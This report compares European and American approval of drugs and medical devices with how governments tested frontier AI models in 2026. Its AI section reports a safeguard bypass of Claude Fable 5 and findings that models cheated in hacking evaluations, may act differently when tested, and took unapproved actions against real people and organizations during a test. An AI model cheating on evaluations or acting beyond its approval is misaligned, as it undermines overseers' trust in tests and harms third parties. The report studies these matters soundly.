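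The two systems also demand different evidence. For the highest-risk devices, the FDA requires proof of safety and effectiveness, which often means randomized trials with thousands of patients. The EU required proof of safety and performance, which smaller trials could usually provide. But American review is less strict for many devices, which need only be "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. *From Registry to Reality* notes that the US Institute of Medicine called for an end to that pathway because it could not assure safety and effectiveness.

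Outsiders can see little of what European certifiers, known as notified bodies, do. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reports that one notified body told a researcher it was "working on behalf of the manufacturer" and considered clinical data commercially sensitive. In *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014) had to use Austrian reimbursement reports in place of the evidence behind CE marks. Of the 27 newly certified heart devices they studied, only seven also had FDA approval.

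### Safety alerts for devices approved first in Europe

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new cardiovascular, orthopedic and neurologic devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, 62 of the 232 devices that the EU had approved first (27%) had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 that the United States had approved first (14%). Those 232 devices include 103 that the FDA had not approved at all.

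Hwang and colleagues then adjusted for time, medical field, regulatory pathway, company size and whether a device was approved only in the EU. After adjustment, devices approved first in the EU had alerts and recalls at 2.9 times the rate of the others. The 95% confidence interval is 1.4 to 6.2, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

Companies decide where to apply first, which complicates the comparison. For devices that reached Europe first, the median delay before American approval was one month if they only had to match an existing product and 36 months if they needed a full new application, according to *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, a report from the cardiology news site TCTMD. Companies therefore had the strongest reason to start in Europe with their most novel devices, which are also the most likely to have unknown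 faults. Adjusting for the regulatory pathway removes only part of this problem.

Poor European records probably bias the result the other way. Grennan and Town note that the EU had no public database of device recalls, so Hwang and colleagues may have missed alerts about devices sold only in Europe. Alerts are also an imprecise measure of harm because they can concern either minor or fatal defects.

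The device industry has cited reports by the Boston Consulting Group that found no difference in recalls between Europe and the United States for devices sold in both. But those reports leave out devices that the FDA kept off the American market. A 2012 review, *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, notes that AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, funded one consulting firm's comparison of recalls. The FDA responded to the Boston reports with a study of 12 devices that had a CE mark but no American approval. Four had caused significant harm to patients, and the other eight would have failed the FDA's effectiveness standard. The FDA chose those 12 cases, so they don't show how common such devices were.

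Even if the whole gap in alerts is real, the EU's lower standard of evidence, rather than carelessness by private certifiers, could explain it. A public agency that applied the same standard might have approved the same devices.

### What stricter stent testing would have cost and gained

Grennan and Town estimated the value of that extra evidence using data on the stents bought between 2004 and 2013 by 372 American hospitals and 416 hospitals in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the UK. European doctors could choose among 39 stents on average and American doctors among 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. But companies had published a trial before launch for 20% of the European products, compared with 86% of the American ones, and the typical European trial had 280 patients, compared with 1,313 in the typical American trial.

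To see whether doctors valued the additional evidence, Grennan and Town looked at how European hospitals used stents that were still in American trials. Use of these stents rose and became steadier over time, as one would expect if doctors were learning from the results. Use of stents that were not in American trials neither rose nor became steadier. European doctors apparently learned a lot from trials and almost nothing from using the stents, perhaps because nobody systematically recorded which patients had received which stent.

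Grennan and Town used these patterns to model how testing affects doctors' choices. The table shows some of their estimates, which hold prices and the range of products fixed. The shortfall is the gap between the benefit that doctors expected from the stent they chose and the benefit it delivered, converted into dollars.

| Testing before sale | Examined patients who receive a stent | Average shortfall per stent |
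|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | $1,096 |
| EU requirements | 24.0% | $560 |
| EU requirements plus 6 months of trials | 26.4% | $429 |
| EU requirements plus 18 months | 29.0% | $292 |
| EU requirements plus 30 months | 30.3% | $221 |

The first six additional months reduce the shortfall by $131 per stent, but the last six reduce it by only $31. Each month also delays access and costs the company about $1.6 million, so some products would never be launched. In the model, the trial length that best balances these effects is 16 to 17 months longer than the EU required. Requiring trials of that length would have raised total surplus, the combined gain to buyers and manufacturers, by 3.9% to 6.3%, depending on how many companies gave up on launching. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best policy in the model.

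These gains fall by more than half, to between 1.0% and 2.7%, once the model includes what European doctors learn from American trials. The lower figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the United States had dropped its additional requirements, Europe would have lost 6.4% of its surplus. Europe was getting much of the benefit of strict testing while American patients bore the delay. A lenient system may look adequate only because a stricter one operates beside it, and a single authority with European standards would have lost the benefit of strict testing for both regions.

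The study covers only one product, bought by specialists who follow new trials closely. Both regions required similar basic safety evidence, so the estimates concern how well stents work more than whether they are dangerous. They also leave out any effect of strict rules on which devices companies try to invent. Monitoring after approval might be a cheaper alternative to long trials. In the model, surplus would rise by 15% to 18% if monitoring were free and taught doctors as much as trials do, though Grennan and Town treat this as an extreme case.

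### The PIP scandal and the law that followed

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. Its inspectors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never tested the implants or examined the company's business records. By the time French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

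A public agency might have missed the fraud too, since PIP hid the evidence from visitors. But the FDA had inspected PIP's factory in 2000 and sent the company a warning letter about how it made a different, saline-filled implant. TÜV had little reason to inspect a paying client as closely, and little legal duty to do so. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body has no general obligation to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although it must act if it has evidence that a device may break the rules.

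The EU passed a stricter device law the same year. It requires stronger clinical evidence and unannounced inspections, and it made every notified body qualify again under tougher rules. Companies must now tell a notified body if another has refused the same device, which makes it harder to shop for a lenient one. The law began to apply in 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. Too few notified bodies had qualified to reassess all the existing devices in time, so the EU extended the deadlines to 2027 for the riskiest devices and 2028 for others. As a result, patients used devices certified under the old rules for longer, and companies faced delays in getting new certificates.

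On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the EU's medical device law. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* reports that the proposal would relax the risk classification of some devices, end fixed five-year recertification, create a route for breakthrough devices and make certifiers' timelines more predictable. The European Parliament's health committee kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In late November 2026 Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* reported that the full Parliament would vote in December.

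In *Medizinprodukte*, the German certifiers' association TÜV-Verband welcomed some of the changes that member governments support but warned that fewer independent checks would leave safety gaps. Its members earn money from those checks. BioMed Alliance (2026), which speaks for health professionals and has no such financial interest, also warned against weakening safety standards and the transparency of clinical evidence.

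This evidence does not isolate the effect of competition between certifiers, because the EU and the United States differ in their standards of evidence as well as in who applies them. A better test would compare similar devices certified by different notified bodies to see whether those certified by the most popular bodies were recalled more often. Secrecy has made this comparison difficult. The 2012 review describes British researchers who asked the makers of 192 withdrawn or recalled devices which body had approved them and on what clinical data, but only four manufacturers supplied the information.

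### How often the FDA and the EMA agree

The FDA and the EMA are both public agencies that apply broadly similar standards, and each decides only for its own market. Comparing their decisions on the same drug shows what a second independent review changes.

Kashoki and colleagues (2020), officials from the FDA and the EMA, compared the agencies' decisions on 107 applications for new drugs from 2014 to 2016. The agencies agreed on 91% of their initial decisions, and on 98% after companies resubmitted applications or asked for re-examination, according to a legal summary by Paquet. Brennan (2019), in *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval*, reports that the FDA initially declined eight drugs that the EMA approved, and the EMA initially declined one that the FDA approved.

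The agencies disagreed most often because they reached different conclusions about whether the drug worked, and next most often because companies had submitted different clinical data. Some disagreements were only procedural. Where the EMA pauses its review, the FDA more often declines the application and lets the company resubmit. Most drugs that the FDA approved on a second attempt were approved with the same additional data that the EMA had received during its original review.

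Companies usually apply to the FDA first, so European patients wait a little longer, but the EMA often has better evidence when it decides, such as longer follow-up or another trial. The EMA reports that it was more likely to grant standard approval in such cases. Of 25 cancer drugs, the FDA gave accelerated approval to 12, and the EMA used its comparable options for seven.

Much of a 91% agreement rate could arise by chance, because two agencies that each approved 90% of applications at random would agree 82% of the time. The FDA and the EMA also run joint working groups, give some companies parallel advice and follow the same international guidelines, so their errors are probably correlated.

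Agencies agree less often when decisions leave more room for judgment. According to the FDA, it and the EMA reached the same result for 95% of the generics submitted to both from 2017 to 2020, although it did not check whether the data were similar. They agreed much less often on the early requests for special support described above. In a small sample, *New drug submissions in Canada* identified five drugs for which the Canadian agency and the EMA had considered the same information. Two were approved in Europe, but the companies withdrew their applications in Canada.

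Only two of the 107 drugs still had different outcomes at the end, and both were approved in Europe but not in the United States. One was ataluren, for a rare muscle-wasting disease. The EMA's committee later recommended against renewing its authorization because further data had not confirmed that it worked, according to EMA's *Translarna*. This fits the prediction that drugs only one agency approved fail more often than drugs both approved, but one drug is too few to test it.

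### Lecanemab

Lecanemab, sold as Leqembi, is an antibody that removes amyloid plaques from the brains of people with early Alzheimer's disease. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in January 2023, based on its effect on the plaques, and full approval that July, after a trial of 1,795 patients. According to the FDA, all the members of its advisory committee had voted that the trial verified a clinical benefit.

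In July 2024 the EMA's committee recommended refusing the drug based on the same trial. It was the second Alzheimer's antibody the committee had opposed, after Aduhelm in December 2021 (Alzheimer's Disease International, *EMA’s advisory committee (CHMP) recommends not granting marketing authorization for lecanemab*, 2024). Over 18 months, patients on lecanemab worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point dementia scale, compared with 1.66 points for patients on placebo. The committee considered this 0.45-point difference too small to justify the risk of brain swelling and bleeding (EMA, 2024).

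The company, Eisai, asked for a re-examination and proposed excluding patients with two copies of the ApoE4 gene, which raises the risk of these side effects. EMA (2024) gives the results for the remaining patients.

| | All patients | Patients with one or no copy of ApoE4 |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the trial | 1,795 | 1,521 |
| Worsening on lecanemab | 1.21 points | 1.22 points |
| Worsening on placebo | 1.66 points | 1.75 points |
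| Brain swelling on lecanemab | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| Small brain bleeds on lecanemab | 16.9% | 12.9% |

If the trial divided patients with two copies evenly between drug and placebo, these figures imply that about a third of those treated had brain swelling. Most cases caused no symptoms, but some patients had large bleeds that put them in hospital. In November 2024 the committee recommended approval for the narrower group, with repeated brain scans and a register of patients. The European Commission asked the committee to consider newer safety information, then authorized the drug on 15 April 2025, according to Alzheimer Europe (2025).

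The two agencies agreed on the facts. The FDA also warns that patients with two copies face a higher risk and recommends a genetic test before treatment, but it leaves the decision to doctors and patients. The American approval still had no genetic restriction in July 2026, according to Eisai's *FDA Approves LEQEMBI IQLIK(R) (lecanemab-irmb) Subcutaneous Injection as an Initiation Dose* (2026).

The second review therefore led to a more cautious approval in Europe, 21 months after full approval in the United States. It protected the patients most likely to be harmed but delayed a small benefit for everyone else. Whether this benefited patients overall depends on how much half a point on the scale matters to them, which a third agency could not have settled either.

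In the cases above, a second review mainly affected whether patients could get a drug with doubtful benefits.

### Sharing the review but not the decision

The FDA started Project Orbis in 2019 to review cancer drugs jointly with other regulators, including those of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK. The members of the Access Consortium review drugs jointly in a similar way.

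In the fullest version of Project Orbis, a company applies to the FDA and one or more partners at about the same time. The agencies discuss the application and exchange questions and drafts, then each decides under its own law. When a company applies to a partner later, the agencies can still share part of the work. If the FDA has already finished, it can send the partner its completed review, which is similar to how the UK now relies on foreign approvals. In the first Orbis project, the American, Australian and Canadian agencies approved a drug combination for a type of uterine cancer on the same day in September 2019.

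Like other joint reviews, Orbis shortens the wait in smaller countries but makes the reviews less independent. By the rough formula for correlated reviewers given earlier, five agencies whose judgments correlate at 0.8 are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent agencies.

However, other agencies do not simply copy the FDA's cancer decisions. *FDA first to global follow-on* examined how other regulators handled cancer drugs after the FDA had approved them through expedited routes. Australia's decision fully matched the FDA's in only five of 18 cases, and those five took no less time than the rest. Of the EMA's 28 decisions, 19 relied on the same main trials as the FDA's but differed in at least one part of the analysis. The study covers expedited cancer drugs in general and does not isolate the effect of Orbis. Researchers could isolate it by comparing how often Australia departs from the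 FDA on Orbis drugs and on similar drugs reviewed outside Orbis. If the Orbis drugs show far fewer differences in permitted uses and warnings, shared work is probably replacing some independent review.

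## Who tests frontier AI models before release in 2026?

Most governments that test frontier AI models have no power to approve or refuse them, unlike the drug agencies that share reviews under Project Orbis, which each keep that power over drugs. In the United States, the UK and the EU, a company can legally release a new model that no public body has tested, although in June 2026 the American government made one company withdraw two models worldwide. China requires clearance before a company offers a chatbot to the public there, but mainly to control what the chatbot tells people.

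The table shows who performs each of the four functions of an approval system as of December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Setting standards | Assessing evidence | Deciding on release | Ordering removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Agencies, through a voluntary framework that they have not published | A Commerce Department testing center and the National Security Agency, by agreement with developers | Formally the developer; in practice the government has asked for limits | Commerce Department, through export controls on disputed legal grounds |
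| California, and New York from January 2027 | State law; developers write their own safety plans | Developers | Developers | No direct power; the state can seek fines |
| United Kingdom | No binding standard for frontier models | AI Security Institute, by agreement with developers | Developers | No dedicated power |
| EU, general-purpose models | EU AI Act and a voluntary code of practice | Developers; the AI Office can run its own evaluations | Developers | European Commission |
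| EU, high-risk systems | EU AI Act and technical standards | Developers, or a notified body for some systems | Developers, or the notified body | National authorities |
| China | National regulations and standards | Developers, then the internet regulator | Internet regulator | Internet regulator |

### The American testing center and the June executive order

The main federal tester is a center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, the Commerce Secretary re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST describes the center's job as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests of dangerous abilities,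 particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

The center already worked with Anthropic and OpenAI. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki's *News CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026* (2026). These agreements cover most of the leading American developers, but none gives the center a veto.

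On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the larger role to the security agencies. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The government also helps select those partners. The order rules out using it to create a mandatory license.

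The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public release could follow much later. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order sets no minimum period and no test that a model must pass. It covers hacking abilities but not biological or chemical risks, which CAISI also tests for.

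Agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. The White House finalized it in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement between the two sides. Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train their models for a published hacking test and attackers could learn from it, but outsiders also cannot see what happens when a model does badly.

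The testing center's independence is also in doubt. On November 8, PBS News carried an Associated Press report, *AP sources* (2026), that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported in June that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. The center published assessments in the following months, but those in NIST's news list since April cover Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

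### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the president signed the order, the government stopped a release by means other than that order. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners could use it for defensive security work.

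According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities at once.

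On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign person could access Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that day. Its other models stayed available. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

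The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a license when a product poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

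The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

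If that is right, the withdrawal removed an ability that attackers could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government has not published an assessment to compare it with. However, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

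The models came back in stages.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Commerce Department requires a license; Anthropic shuts off both models |
| June 23 | An American customer with employees in Canada sues to overturn the order |
| June 26 | Commerce Department lets named organizations use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Commerce Department lifts the controls |
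| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and considered both sets extraordinarily strong. CAISI's experts may have had little influence on the order. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the officials who first weighed in came from the White House, the Treasury and the top of the Commerce Department, and the head of CAISI held technical meetings with the company the following Monday. The head of export controls later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported.

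### What users abroad lost

Users outside the United States went 19 days without either model. The partial return on June 26 did little for them because it covered what Anthropic called a set of US organizations, plus the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Everyone else still needed a license, according to the letter in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

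No other government took part in the decision. Britain's institute had helped test Fable's safeguards, yet British users lost the model along with everyone else. By contrast, an EU order to withdraw a drug applies only in countries with members on the committee reviewing it. The American order took effect worldwide because an American company ran the models and users reached them over the internet. If Anthropic had published the models' weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can use to run a copy, the government could not have recalled them.

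The legal basis for this reach is weak. Exporting usually means sending someone a thing or the knowledge of how to make it, but people who use Fable receive only answers to their questions, not the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls treating this as a release of the model's technology "a considerable stretch". Mayer Brown notes that the department's own advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department that power, which would be unnecessary if the department already had it.

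The department's best counterargument concerns distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, so enough access could transfer some of the technology. But the essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that engineers can also reconstruct a finished program's source code with enough effort, and the export rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The rule on military intelligence users also concerns specific countries, while the letter covered every foreign national, including Canadians. The controls ended 18 days after they began, before any court ruled on these arguments.

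### Voluntary testing after June

The government attached conditions when it lifted the controls. Anthropic agreed to report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on release protocols for future models, and the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back the license requirement, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The executive order had ruled out requiring such approval.

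OpenAI had planned a general release of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it launched the model on June 26 only to a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without any law behind it. The think tank is a regular critic of the administration, but it accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It objects that outsiders cannot see the standard and that a president could use the power to reward friendly companies and punish others. The administration was already in court with Anthropic over a separate Defense Department dispute.

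Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It has promised designated agencies early access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards and staff to help test them. These promises make the next test more thorough, but they are only one company's promises, and the government has not said how it would respond to a bad result.

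### State laws

American states regulate disclosure more than release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state does not test or approve models, but it can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 with similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

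These laws resemble a rule that requires a drug company to publish its trial plan and results but lets it start selling the drug without anyone's permission. Unlike the secret federal framework, they give outsiders a document they can use to check the company's conduct.

President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that aims to discourage state AI laws, partly by attaching conditions to federal funding. It also directs the Federal Trade Commission to explain when a state rule that makes a developer alter a model's "truthful outputs" might count as deceptive. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says the FTC's policy would not itself override state law.

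### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's technology department, is the most visible government tester. AISI says it had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025. No British law requires companies to submit models, so AISI depends on them to provide access voluntarily. Companies gain a skilled outside check and some public credibility, but they could stop cooperating if the results became too embarrassing.

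In April, the institute found that Claude Mythos Preview, the earlier Anthropic model whose hacking skills prompted much of the American debate, was a step up over previous frontier models. It then received a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version completed one simulated cyberattack in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. A test result therefore applies to one version of a model, and developers can change a model in weeks, whereas a drug maker usually cannot change its pill after the trials without telling the regulator.

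In July, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. It also found that allowing a model more computing power during a test changes the result, so a test that tightly limits computing power can make a model look safer than it is. Models may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested.

Testing can cause harm. During a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organizations without the institute's approval. The institute disclosed the incident and tightened the security of its tests, and in October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued a software supply-chain attack.

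### One government test in detail

The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, when it was already on sale but nobody outside the company could yet copy it (CAISI, 2026). Moonshot released the model as an online service on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The institutes published their results on July 23.

The institutes could run only some of their usual cyber tests because of how Moonshot's model was hosted. For comparison, they used results from closed American models with the system-level safeguards switched off, which measures what a model can do if someone gets past its protections. Ordinary users cannot switch these safeguards off, so such testing presumably needs the developer's help.

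The first test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets toward a working attack using 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

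The second test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts and a fixed computing budget. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once, while the two best closed models had done so six and seven times.

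One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is more informative. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company. The institutes still concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had a way in, and that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks.

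They published these scores, the main limits of the method and a comparison with American models. Unlike the EMA's committee, they made no recommendation for or against release, and named no score above which a developer should hold a model back. Moonshot was free to ignore the document, as an American or British developer would have been under its voluntary agreement. After June, though, an American developer would have had to consider what the Commerce Department might do.

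### The EU's division of tasks

The EU AI Act assigns supervision by type of product, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models, including frontier models. A developer whose model needed more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train must notify the Commission within two weeks, because the law presumes that such a model poses systemic risk. The developer itself must evaluate the model, try to provoke dangerous behavior, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

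The EU AI Act doesn't require companies to get approval before releasing a frontier model. Companies that signed the voluntary code of practice of July 2025 have agreed to send the AI Office a safety report when they release one and, in many cases, to have outside evaluators test it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

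This supervision is centralized, since one body acts for all 27 countries, but it starts when the product reaches the market. A comparable drug system would let companies sell first and give the EMA the power to order trials and recalls afterwards.

The EU has separate rules for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, lending and policing. Most developers of these systems check their own compliance. A notified body, the kind of private certifier that approves medical devices, must assess some biometric systems and AI built into products that already need a notified body's certificate. National authorities can order an unsafe system off the market. Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products. These rules are the EU's closest equivalent to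 pre-release approval for AI, but a frontier model does not need a certificate simply because it is powerful.

### China's registration system

Under China's generative AI rules, which date from August 2023, a company that offers the public a service able to shape opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the regulator's local office reviews the application first and can run its own tests on the model. The regulator can order a company to suspend a service and can have foreign services that break the rules blocked.

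Of the systems described here, this one is closest to a marketing authorization, but most of the 31 risks listed in its 2024 technical standard concern content, such as political statements, discrimination and infringement of people's rights. The standard also asks developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that opposes pre-release vetting in the United States, calls the result a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may tell them.

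A model could therefore pass the Chinese review despite being good at hacking, or fail it despite being harmless. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not protect people elsewhere who download a Chinese model's weights. Foreign institutes like CAISI and AISI are often the only public bodies that report on the dangerous abilities of such models.

### Cooperation between institutes

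The American and British institutes cooperate most closely. In April 2024 they signed an agreement to test models jointly and share access to them. AISI's blog lists three joint assessments with the American center: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, OpenAI's o1 a month later, and Kimi K3. The first two took place before release. Both countries also test many models separately. Microsoft, for example, has one agreement with each institute, according to its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

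A wider group, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members include the United States, the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. In July 2025 members ran a joint exercise that tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity threats. In February 2026 they agreed on principles such as making results reproducible and stating what a test is for. They had not settled what information to share with each other, or whether to test a model alone or the whole product built around it, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). The network met again in Seoul in July.

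Britain is also building ties with countries that have less access to frontier models. It signed an agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said many countries wanted to learn from AISI after its Mythos test, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A government that cannot test Mythos itself can read and act on the British results, much as a small drug agency reads a larger one's assessment.

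None of these arrangements requires a country to accept another country's test results. The UK has no national approval that a foreign test could replace, and formally neither does the United States. China's tests measure different things. In the EU, the developer is responsible for evaluating its model and can submit a foreign institute's findings as evidence, but the AI Office can still run its own evaluation.

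The American center's mission also fits poorly with mutual recognition. Besides testing, it has to represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A European regulator could therefore receive test results from a body that is also supposed to argue against European rules.

An article of the EU AI Act comes closest to formal acceptance of foreign assessments. It lets certifiers based outside the EU do the work of notified bodies if their country has an agreement with the EU. Such an agreement would cover certificates for high-risk systems but not evaluations of frontier models.

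## What does the drug evidence imply for approving frontier AI across countries?

No treaty obliges a country to accept another country's decision on a frontier AI model, so governments could still adopt any of the arrangements Europe has tried for drugs. The drug evidence suggests that the arrangement should depend on how a company releases its model. When a company runs a model on its own servers, countries could share the tests and still decide separately. When a company wants to publish a model's weights, a joint decision looks safer because no government can undo the release.

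### How far a frontier model resembles a medicine

Drugs and frontier AI models are most alike in that their developers hold the information regulators need. Drug companies run their own trials, and AI developers know far more about their models than any government does. In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) proposes licensing frontier AI in the United States and argues that developers who need permission have a reason to share what they know. Regulators would also have few products to review, because few companies can afford to train the most capable models.

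Drug regulators know better than AI testers what to measure. When the FDA and the EMA disagreed about the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, they accepted the same result on the same 18-point scale and differed only on whether it was large enough. AI testers have few such measures. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, the independent evaluator METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. METR based this mainly on one machine-learning task and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and interview. Neither the American nor the British government has published a score at which it would oppose a release.

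Unlike a pill, which stays the same after approval, one AI model can be several products. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two sets of safeguards, as their predecessors were. A license would have to cover the model, its filters and its permitted users, and the regulator would need to decide which later changes require a new review.

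Governments also disagree about which models to regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 define which models their rules cover. Fifteen rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces, and only the EU and South Korea use a measurable property of the model itself. The 20 sets of rules address similar subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Regulators first measured the amount of computing used in training, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading developers, gives as an example of a measure that can go wrong. It prefers to cover any model or system within a year of the state of the art on broad benchmarks, but acknowledges that a narrower system could be dangerous and still score poorly. European countries had common legal tests for medicines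 from 1965 and needed thirty more years to reach common decisions, and governments regulating AI would start with less in common.

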